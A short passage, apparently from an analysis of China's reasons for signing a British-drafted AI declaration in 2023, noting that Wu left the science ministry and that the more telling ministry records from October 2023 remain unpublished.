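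Finally, Wu left the science ministry in April 2024, and most of the later statements come from senior leaders, diplomats and scholars whose part, if any, in approving the declaration is unknown. Records from October 2023, such as the ministries' comments on the British draft, would be much better evidence of why China signed, but none has become public.
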